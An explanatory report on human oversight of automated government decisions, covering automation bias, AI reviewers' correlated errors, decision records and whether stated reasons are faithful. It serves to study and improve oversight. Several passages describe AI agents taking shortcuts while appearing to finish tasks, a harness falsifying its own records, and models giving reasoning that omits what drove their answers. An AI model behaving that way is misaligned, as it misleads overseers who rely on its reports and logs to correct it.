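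The effect does not appear everywhere. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' cases for specialists. When the doctors' notes were analysed, those written with the chatbot's help were barely distinguishable from those written without it. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught.

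The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. An official who can accept "partner" with one click but must fill in a two-page form to reject it faces the same temptation to leave an error uncorrected.

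### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such arguments affect people who cannot easily check the answer. They gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations.

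| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, but each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point gap could easily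 be due to chance.

Participants were also poor judges of which explanations to trust. The one-sided argument was a rationalisation, written after the fact by a different model. Participants still rated it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text.

Explanations did much better in one of the experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that the model was right on six out of ten. People who saw only the model's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%. The explanation also raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. People who saw it were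 right on 72.5% of questions overall, compared with the model's 60%, but they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

The same researchers got a different result on visual puzzles. Twenty-seven people chose the missing piece of a pattern, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

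One likely reason for the difference is how easy the explanations were to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the wording of the question, but a description of a visual pattern may be as hard to follow as the puzzle itself. The two experiments also used different models, so this remains a guess.

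There is some evidence from legal work that AI assistance helps reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with American judges and court attorneys on cases in which the defendant never responded. The court must still check that the claim in such a case meets the legal requirements. Their assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and cited the documents behind it. Reviewers who used it were 25.9% faster per requirement on average, and it cut errors by up to 62% on statutory requirements that involved a lot of searching. These are net gains, though, and an assistant can reduce total errors while making its own mistakes harder to notice.

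Mistakes that are almost right may be the hardest to notice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who assessed reports of illegal online content with a language model's help. Their accuracy fell most when the model's error was a near miss, and least when its answer was clearly outside the scope of the question. Reviewers will probably notice if a system calls the claimant's lodger her brother, but they are more likely to miss the error if it lists the address and the payments correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion from them.

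### Changing how people review

Agencies can ask officials to decide before they see the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. But deciding first may also make people cling to their first answer. In the puzzle experiment, where everyone answered first, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Their final answers were 48.8% accurate, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Deciding first therefore suits an agency that wants an independent check on a fallible system, but it can lead officials to reject good advice if the system is much more accurate than they are.

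Many agencies ask officials to give reasons only when they override the system, which makes agreement the easier choice. Asking for reasons either way would make the two choices take similar effort. The veterans' judges now have to do something like this when they reply to the attorneys' memos. The evidence for the idea is indirect and comes mainly from the finding that people correct fewer mistakes when correction takes extra effort. Officials may also respond with stock phrases, so a better form would ask for something specific to the file, such as the strongest evidence that the man is a lodger and why it is unconvincing.

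An agency could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. It could take closed cases in which investigators had established the truth, attach a wrong recommendation to some of them, and mix them into an official's ordinary work. Suppose the official catches 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and also overturns 12 genuine mistakes. If the genuine mistakes were equally easy to spot, there were probably about 20, and the official missed about eight. The near-miss result suggests that genuine mistakes may be harder to spot, so the agency should plant some subtle errors as well. It must also make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant.

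Researchers use the same method to test AI reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in research papers, for example by changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place and leaving the correct figure elsewhere. A similar test of benefits decisions might change a decision letter to list fourteen payments when the bank record shows four.

None of this helps much if officials have no time to read. A veterans' judge had to decide 25–30 cases a week, many with thousands of pages of exhibits, which leaves 80 to 96 minutes per case in a 40-hour week. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) reports that in 2013 the Social Security Administration capped its judges at 960 decisions a year as part of its efforts to improve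 quality. That is about 20 a week, or two hours each.

A cap on caseloads is a reasonable precaution, though it is unclear whether time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree and that the effect may depend on the task. An agency could test this in its own work by giving some officials fewer cases, planting the same errors in everyone's cases, and comparing how many each group catches.

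### What override rates can show

The rate at which officials override automated recommendations is easy to collect, but by itself it is little help in judging how well they catch errors. Departments often defend these recommendations by pointing out that officials can and do reject them, even though rejecting a recommendation can also introduce an error. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, and an official overrides 100 of its decisions, a rate of 10%. Accuracy rises to 100% if those were the 100 wrong decisions, but falls to 80% if they were all correct.

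*Man and machine* (2026) reviews two studies of American judges who use pretrial risk scores. In one, an experiment, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. The other covered 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. The better judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although the address did little to predict misconduct. If an agency told all of these judges to override the algorithm less, it would lose good overrides as well as bad ones.

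The override rate is more useful when compared with a random sample of cases in which investigators have established the facts. If the sample shows that the system is wrong in 10% of cases and officials override 2%, they leave mistakes uncorrected in at least 8% of cases. The figure is higher if some of the overrides were wrong.

Large differences between officials are also worth investigating. Ho, Marcus and Ray mention two disability judges in the same office, with the same population of claimants, who granted 89% and 19% of claims. A gap that large means many outcomes depended on which judge got the case, though it doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

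### AI models as reviewers

A language model can read every file and doesn't get tired, so agencies may want to use one to check another. Whether this works depends largely on how often the two make the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. In a yes-or-no case such as "partner or not", two wrong answers always match, so the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong.

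AI reviewers are too generous because they mark a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave 1,000 items to nine models and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If k reviewers have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth roughly

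k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent reviewers. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An agency that treated a unanimous panel as near-certain proof would have been wrong on all 51.

Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models for grading work, and the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human graders who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed. A second company's model seems to help somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, 52.2% of the defects found by either of two reviews were found by both when the same model did the reviews, compared with 37–46%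 when different models did. These figures don't show how often the reviews missed the same defects.

AI reviewers are also open to persuasion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) showed 14 models answers with and without plausible explanations. When given explanations, the models rejected right answers less often, by about 11 percentage points on average, but they also rejected wrong answers less often. They became more lenient without clearly getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect varied widely among models, and two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were nearly unaffected.

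*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Telling the judge to ignore earlier claims doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of them are true and lead to useful corrections. An agency could instead have the reviewing model examine the file and reach its own conclusion without seeing the original system's, then compare the two conclusions.

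### Green's critique of human oversight

If reviewers miss so many errors, a law that requires human review may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. The policies still give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the official who approved the decision.

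Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the proposal, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight.

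Green's critique concerns people who check a decision as the system makes it. It applies less directly to a tribunal that hears the claimant months later, with new evidence and without a queue of recommendations to approve. Some newer results make his reading of the research look too pessimistic. People with explanations outperformed the model on the law school questions, and court reviewers made fewer errors with a well-designed assistant. These results suggest that oversight can work under particular conditions, which is a good reason to demand the evidence Green wants.

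Passi and Singh (2026) accept much of the diagnosis but would rather repair human oversight. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they understand its limits, can see what it did, can control it, and can step in early enough to matter. They say developers should make agents' work easier to inspect, and organisations that use agents should give reviewers time, training and authority.

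They also point out that better agents can be harder to oversee, because people stop expecting mistakes. The mammogram experiment, which began with ten correct suggestions, is consistent with this. Planting errors is one way to keep reviewers alert as a system improves.

The EU data protection supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that explanations improve it and that reviewers have real authority to decide. The paper describes oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions.

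The EU's AI Act requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the organisation using the system, rather than the supplier, controls many causes of this bias, such as how work is organised. They add that the bias would be difficult to prove in court because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

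Green's remedy would require an agency to prove that its oversight works before it can use an algorithm, which gives the agency an incentive to choose a lenient test. The veterans' board had the same incentive. Its institutional safeguard included random samples, a specialist team and annual figures for Congress, and those figures reassured Congress for years although the review was not improving decisions. Someone outside the agency should therefore plant the errors, or investigate the sample, and publish how many the reviewers missed.

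## What a decision record must contain

A decision record consists of what was preserved from the time of the decision: the evidence considered, the rule applied, the steps taken and the reasons given. When the GAO examined four years of the veterans' board's reviews, the board had lost the original data for two of those years. An overseer of a single automated decision has the same difficulty if nobody kept the material behind it.

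Agencies keep other documents that can be mistaken for a decision record. A log lists events and times. In the benefit case, it might show that the language-model agent opened the sister's letter at 10:03 and stopped the payments at 10:04, but not why the letter made no difference. System documentation describes what the software is supposed to do. Daily practice often differs, so Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, insist on recording what actually happens. An explanation gives an account of the decision, but someone can write it at any time, even after the claimant has complained. A decision record may include a log and an explanation if both were made at the time of the decision.

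### Reasons given at the time

American courts take that proviso seriously. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order that stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they had bought during the company's reorganisation. The Commission had relied on principles that it thought earlier courts had established, but the Court found that those principles did not support the order. The Court held that it could judge the order only on the grounds the Commission had actually used, as the record disclosed them, even if other grounds might have justified it. The case went back to the Commission, which "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

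In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a decision for which the government had given no reasons. Federal law barred spending on a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane road through a park in Memphis without stating why he thought there was none. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government defended his decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalisations and ordered a review based on everything the Secretary had before him when he decided. It did not require formal findings, but if the papers did not reveal his reasoning, the trial court could make the officials testify, which American courts normally avoid.

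Testimony is much less useful after an automated decision. A court can question the people who configured the system, but none of them remembers deciding that this claimant had a partner. A language model asked about it today will generate new text.

An agency may later elaborate on the reasons it gave for a decision, but it may not add new ones. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting homeland security secretary, ended DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work. Her only reason was that the programme was unlawful. A judge found this inadequate and gave the department a chance to explain it more fully. Nine months after Duke's announcement, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, offered three reasons: DACA was unlawful,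 its legality was at least doubtful, and there were policy grounds for ending it. The Court refused to consider the last two because Duke had not relied on them. An agency that wants to rely on new reasons must make a new decision and follow the proper procedure.

Under that rule, if the department had stopped our claimant's benefit because of the shared address and the fourteen payments of £450, it could later explain why it believed the payments were shared household money. It could not add that a neighbour had seen the couple on holiday together unless it made a new decision that the claimant could answer.

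The government objected, with Justice Kavanaugh's support, that requiring a new decision would be an empty formality. The agency may reach the same result, as the second *Chenery* decision shows. But Chief Justice Roberts answered that the rule lets the public respond to an agency's reasons in time, gives people confidence that those reasons are not just convenient arguments for court, and spares everyone from having to respond to reasons that keep changing. Kavanaugh would have applied the rule only to arguments by lawyers, not to explanations by the agency's own officials. Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". His argument is even stronger for software. A language model can write twenty plausible justifications in a minute, so an agency's ability to produce one later is very weak evidence that it had one when it made the decision.

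### What the law requires in a statement of reasons

English administrative law has no general duty to give reasons, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, although it sometimes requires them for important decisions. Other legal systems require more. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901, under which written reasons required by another Act must "set out the findings on material questions of fact" and refer to the evidence for those findings.

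EU institutions have a general duty to state reasons for their decisions. The EU's Court of Justice requires them to disclose their reasoning clearly and treats an inadequate statement as a procedural defect, even if the decision itself was lawful. Article 86 of the AI Act also entitles people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

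These requirements leave out a good deal. A letter to our claimant could satisfy the Australian rule by stating the finding that the man is her partner and citing the address match and the bank data. It would not have to state how long the finding lasts or what it does not prove.

### Ten questions for a record

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, calls a record sufficient if it is true and allows a reader who has only the record and the items it cites to explain the decision, bound it (see how far anyone may rely on it), re-derive it, and challenge it. Re-deriving a decision means working through it again to see whether the same result follows. If that is impossible, perhaps because the decision depended on someone's judgement, the record can meet the requirement by explaining why.

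Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. The right-hand column shows answers a record might contain for the claimant whose lodger the agent mistook for a partner.

| Question | Entry in the benefit case |
| --- | --- |
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The department's data match suggested that the claimant lives with a partner. |
| Why was this not already settled? | She says the man is her lodger. The address and payments fit either account, and there is no written agreement. |
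| What material did the decider use? | Address record; bank data showing fourteen monthly payments of £450; her statement; her sister's letter. Nobody interviewed the man. |
| Who or what decided? | The agent, version 2.3, for which a named officer is responsible. No official read the file. |
| Under which rule, and how did the decider apply it? | "Living together as a married couple." The agent treated the payments as shared finances and gave the letter little weight because a relative wrote it. |
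| What status resulted, where and for how long? | She counts as having a partner for Universal Credit from 1 April, until her circumstances change or the department revises the decision. |
| What does the status not establish? | That she was dishonest, or that she had a partner before 1 April. |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | The man still lives at the address. |
| Can someone re-derive the decision? | Partly. The department kept the file, instructions and model version, but a second run may weigh the letter differently. |
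| How and where can she challenge it? | She can ask the department to reconsider, then appeal to a tribunal. Messages about rent or a statement from the man would help. |

The decision is wrong, but this is a good record of it. A tribunal can see straight away that nobody spoke to the man and that the agent discounted the letter only because of who wrote it.

Brandes justifies each question by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking what a reader could no longer do with it. For example, without the entry on what the status does not establish, a fraud investigator might read "has a partner" as "lied about having a partner". Brandes had already designed a record format and wrote the questions with it in mind, and doesn't claim that this is the only possible list. The questions are unnecessary when there was nothing to settle. If a program moves a claimant to the higher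 Universal Credit rate on her 25th birthday, an ordinary log entry is enough.

People can judge a record in several ways, and Brandes keeps four of them apart:

- Conformance is whether the record has the right form, with every required field filled in and no conflicting dates. Software can check this.
- Adequacy is whether the answers are specific enough to use. "Contact the responsible team" would fill the field for challenges without helping the claimant, and it takes a reader to notice.
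- Fidelity is whether the record is true. If the agent never opened the sister's letter, the entry about its weight is false, but an overseer needs evidence from outside the record to discover that.
- Merits are whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record has to be adequate and faithful, but the decision in it can still be wrong.

### How records fail

To see what software can check, Brandes invented three records: one about a disputed label in a dataset, one about permission to publish a photograph, and one about a change to a clinical trial's registered outcome. Brandes then made 164 variants of them, each with one defect. A basic format check rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which three stricter checks caught. Brandes designed the defects and the checks together, so the counts don't show how well the checks would work on real records.

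The format check accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Even the stricter checks accepted a false record, in which Brandes had rewritten a disagreement among the people labelling an item as a unanimous vote. Someone could have discovered the rewrite only by checking the labelling platform's own log. A truthful record of a mistaken decision also passed, though a careful reader could have found the mistake. The rule covered changes made after a trial had begun enrolling patients, but the evidence in the record showed that the change came before the trial started.

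Brandes also examined real records from online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when restricting content or accounts, and platforms send a version to a public database. Brandes judged that the database's format fully covers four of the ten questions and partly covers two. It has no field for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, and how to challenge it.

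Platforms could have covered these four points in free text, but only two of 25 statements from 25 platforms addressed any of them. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which hints at uncertainty. The other told a host how to regain permission to offer short stays. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for that explanation. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

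The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder was involved. The statements' failure to explain how to challenge a decision is also less serious than it looks, because Brandes saw only the public versions, and the law requires the notice sent to the user to include this information. The sample is still good evidence that a required field can be filled in without giving the information it is meant to collect.

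### Records of the whole process

Even a perfect record of our claimant's case might not show why the system tends to misclassify lodgers as partners. If a model learned this error from officials' old decisions, the cause is the choice of training data, which was made long before her claim.

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep records at every stage of an automated process, an approach they call reviewability. They take the idea from English administrative law and divide the process into four stages.

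- Commissioning covers why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it assessed and what it bought. The department should keep its contract, for example, and the contract should oblige the supplier to provide information for audits.
- Model building covers where the data came from, which measures stood in for things that nobody could observe directly, and how the developers tested the model. Here an overseer could learn that "partner" in the training data meant "an official decided that she had a partner".
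- Decision-making covers the inputs and outputs in each case, the software version, what the official saw on the screen, and what happened to the claimant afterwards.
- Investigation covers earlier audits, what they found, what the organisation changed and what it disclosed to outsiders.

Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of individual records to later work, and Brandes's ten questions could partly fill that gap. The two proposals suit different overseers, because a tribunal hearing one appeal mainly needs the record of that decision, while a regulator investigating thousands of decisions also needs the records from commissioning and model building.

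Neither proposal requires recording everything. A department that stored every bank statement its software processed would create a serious privacy risk, and an overseer might miss the one relevant page among thousands. Cobbe and colleagues suggest asking who will need to review each stage, then keeping information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to those people.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. This requirement takes effect on the same postponed dates as the Act's human oversight rules, so benefits systems need not comply until 2 December 2027. The article does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute, or who should write them. A European standard on logging was still awaiting approval in late September 2026.

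### Why somebody else should write part of the record

An organisation that writes its own records can leave out whatever makes it look bad. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), Zhao and colleagues prove that a log written only by the party under audit can't show that it is complete.

Suppose the department claims that an official approved every decision to stop a benefit in March. The agent's log lists two stopped payments, both with approvals. Those may be the only two, or the agent may have stopped a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Since a verdict of "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, the auditor can only report that the claim is undecidable.

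A digital signature does not prove that a log is complete, because the agent can sign an incomplete log as easily as a complete one. The payment system's records might reveal missing entries, if a separate team runs the system and every stopped payment leaves a record there. Suppose those records show that the agent stopped three payments, but a complete approval log that the agent can't alter shows only two approvals. The unapproved stop is enough to refute the department's claim that every stop was approved. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every stopped payment with an approval.

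Zhao and colleagues would have the department first define its claim: what counts as approval, which cases and period the claim covers, which records would show whether it is true, who writes those records, and how the auditor will decide. Their proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and beyond the control of the party under audit. If the auditor is investigating the whole department, the department's own payment system doesn't qualify, and claimants' bank statements would be better.

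In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks. In all of them, only the harness, the software that runs the AI agent, wrote the record of what the agent did. They then made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. They had also given the harness a hash chain, a series of digital fingerprints meant to show whether an entry was changed after it was written. Every false record passed the hash chain's check because the entries were false from the start.

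Careful reading helped only somewhat. In a separate test with 115 altered records, one AI reader noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered originals. Another noticed 85% but suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people noticed 37%. When Dai and colleagues compared records with a ledger kept outside the harness, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

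The ledger also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests. The records still looked complete, so they could mislead an overseer without anyone intending it.

### What the humanities grants record revealed

A lawsuit over cancelled research grants shows how much an overseer can learn from what officials typed into a chatbot. In early 2025, two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports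 that DOGE then based its decision to end more than 1,400 grants on the answers.

ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to be "inclusive". It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because it explored an event that affected Black civil rights. Its whole analysis of a study of the plastics industry was "#DEI". In May 2026 a federal court ruled the grant cancellations unconstitutional because the government had penalised ideas it disliked and references to a particular race or sex.

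The prompt was especially revealing because the words "relate at all" gave the criterion, and the saved outputs showed how ChatGPT had applied it. A spreadsheet with "DEI" beside 1,400 grants would not have shown what the label meant. In Brandes's terms, the conversation showed which rule the decider used and how. Since DOGE asked the same question about each grant, the prompt was evidence about all of those decisions.

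The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had merely provided context. The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were "the Government's own". The court could therefore hold the government responsible without settling whether ChatGPT's stated reasons had actually produced its answers. Ascher notes that such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

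The same reasoning applies to a benefits agent. An instruction such as "treat regular transfers between adults as evidence of a couple" may affect more claimants than any single finding, so the department should keep the agent's full, dated instructions as well as its conclusions.

### Defensive and falsified paperwork

One objection is that officials who know somebody will read their records will write for that reader. They may copy stock phrases, leave out doubts or falsify entries.

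For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues asked 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems how record-keeping had affected their organisations. Fifty-eight said it had changed the organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. Some described colleagues who took more care over their work. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

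The survey only partly supports the objection. It shows that evasion happens but not how often people falsify records, because the 23 include everyone whose colleagues pushed back in any way. The respondents came from an online panel and mostly had five years' experience or less, and few organisations would disclose that they had falsified records. The 50 who approved of the change were giving their own opinion, and the survey did not measure whether decisions improved.

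Some resistance may be justified. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". If the department used its decision records to rank officials by speed, the officials would have a reason to hide every doubtful case. The department could reduce that temptation by keeping these records out of performance reviews.

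Overseers can catch some of the rest. They could easily expose the bulk edits if an outside body regularly received copies of the records, or just their digital fingerprints. They can find stock phrases by comparing many records. Brandes found that example records from five unrelated fields used the same wording in their sections on challenges, although each record had passed every check on its own. An overseer could also pick 50 benefit decisions a month and compare the evidence listed in each record with the documents the claimant says she sent.

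None of these checks would catch an official who recorded a respectable reason when making the decision but acted on a different one. DOGE's staff could have asked ChatGPT which projects had the least scholarly value, saved that conversation, and then cancelled only the ones about race.

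## Whether a system's stated reasons are its actual reasons

A language model can give a plausible reason for a finding that it reached in some other way, even if nobody meant to mislead. Suppose the agent writes to our claimant that fourteen payments of £450 show that she and the man share their finances. An overseer can ask both whether this is why the agent concluded that she has a partner and whether it is a good reason to conclude that, and the answers may differ.

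A system's process is what the software did to get from the case file to the finding. An explanation is an account of that process, and it is true or false. A justification is an argument that the finding is right, and it can be sound however the finding was reached. For example, a letter might cite certain payments as the reason for finding that someone has a partner. If the agent would have reached that finding whatever the payments were, the stated reason is a rationalisation, which is a false explanation but may still be a fair justification.

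A tribunal that decides the case again needs only justifications. It can weigh the payments itself, so it loses little if they played no part in the agent's finding. The evidence-sufficiency test also works without a true explanation, because it compares the finding with the evidence. But the rest of unreasonableness review tests the decider's reasoning, so it needs a true explanation. If the explanation is false, the overseer checks reasoning that never took place, and nobody examines the real reason.

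Even after a successful appeal, a false explanation might lead the department to change how the agent treats rent payments while the real cause of the error continues to affect other claimants.

### Where the reasons come from

A rule-based program can print a trace of the conditions it checked and the results: same address, yes; payments in three consecutive months, yes; treat as a couple. The trace comes from the same steps that produced the finding, so it is normally a true explanation. But the claimant may not receive the trace. If programmers wrote the decision letters separately and forgot to update them when the rule changed, the letter could cite a condition the program no longer applies.

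Reasons for a statistical score usually come from a second calculation. SHAP values, like those in the documentation of Denmark's Really Single model, divide a score among the inputs. Suppose the model gives these scores, depending on which of two inputs it has:

| Inputs available | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Shared address only | 0.50 |
| Payments only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.87 |

Adding the address raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.47 if it comes after the payments. The average, 0.335, is the address's share. The payments get 0.235 by the same method, and the two shares add up to 0.57, the difference between 0.30 and 0.87.

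If the department stops benefits at a score of 0.80, neither input was enough alone, and removing either would have saved the claimant's benefit. A letter stating that the address contributed most would be accurate, but it would leave out this information, which she needs. Each input's share also depends on what the analyst substitutes for a missing input, such as the average claimant's data or a typical single person's. Other methods fit a simple model that approximates the complicated one for cases similar to hers, but the approximation can be wrong.

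A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. Reasons written after the answer therefore cannot have influenced it. Reasons written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can influence it because the model draws on them when it writes the answer. But the text does not show the calculations behind each word, which involve vast arrays of numbers, so the model may in effect have settled on its answer before writing any reasoning.

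The department may not have the full text of a system's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues what AI companies let their customers see, records that OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries and the length of the hidden text, but not the text. Anthropic offered full or summarised reasoning, though some of its models omitted it by default. This information dates from May 2026, and the companies' practices may have changed. Summarising creates another chance for a reason to be left out, so an agency should find out which version its overseers will get before it buys a system.

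### Testing a stated reason

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what led the system to its answer. The standard test is to change one input and run the system again. If the answer changes but the stated reason does not, the reason has left out something that affected the answer.

Suppose the claimant's file contains a "high risk" flag from an old fraud model, which the agent's stated reasons never mention. The overseer makes one copy of the file without the flag and another without the payments, then runs the agent 100 times on each version to allow for random variation.

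| Version of the file | Runs that found a partner | Runs that gave the flag as a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92 | 0 |
| Payments removed | 88 | 0 |
| Flag removed | 35 | 0 |

Removing the flag reverses the usual result, although the agent never cited it as a reason. The agent did cite the payments, but removing them makes so little difference that the change could easily be due to chance. These results are good evidence that the letter's explanation is unfaithful. If the flag is legally irrelevant, they also give the overseer a ground for setting the decision aside, which the letter alone would not have revealed.

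This does not prove that the agent ignored the payments. When the flag is present, the agent may treat either the address or the payments as enough, so removing only one would not change its decision. The overseer should remove them both separately and together.

Nor can the test show what happened in the run that stopped her benefit. The agent found a partner in 35 runs without the flag, and the original decision might have been like one of those. It might be fairer to ask the department to show that the flag made no difference, since the department put it in the file. (A conventional statistical model is simpler to test because it normally returns the same score every time.)

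The overseer also has to think of changing the flag. Software can help by removing items from the file one at a time, but this may miss an influence that depends on several items together or on the agent's instructions.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now obsolete, and the figures should not be applied to current ones.

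Suppose a fraud flag influences 30% of an agent's decisions, and the agent's written reasoning mentions the flag in a quarter of those. If the reasoning includes "flagged as high risk, so the man is probably her partner", the overseer has strong evidence of a flaw. If it doesn't mention the flag, the probability that the flag influenced the decision falls only from 30% to about 24%. An overseer should therefore take an admission in the reasoning seriously, but not treat the absence of one as proof that nothing improper happened.

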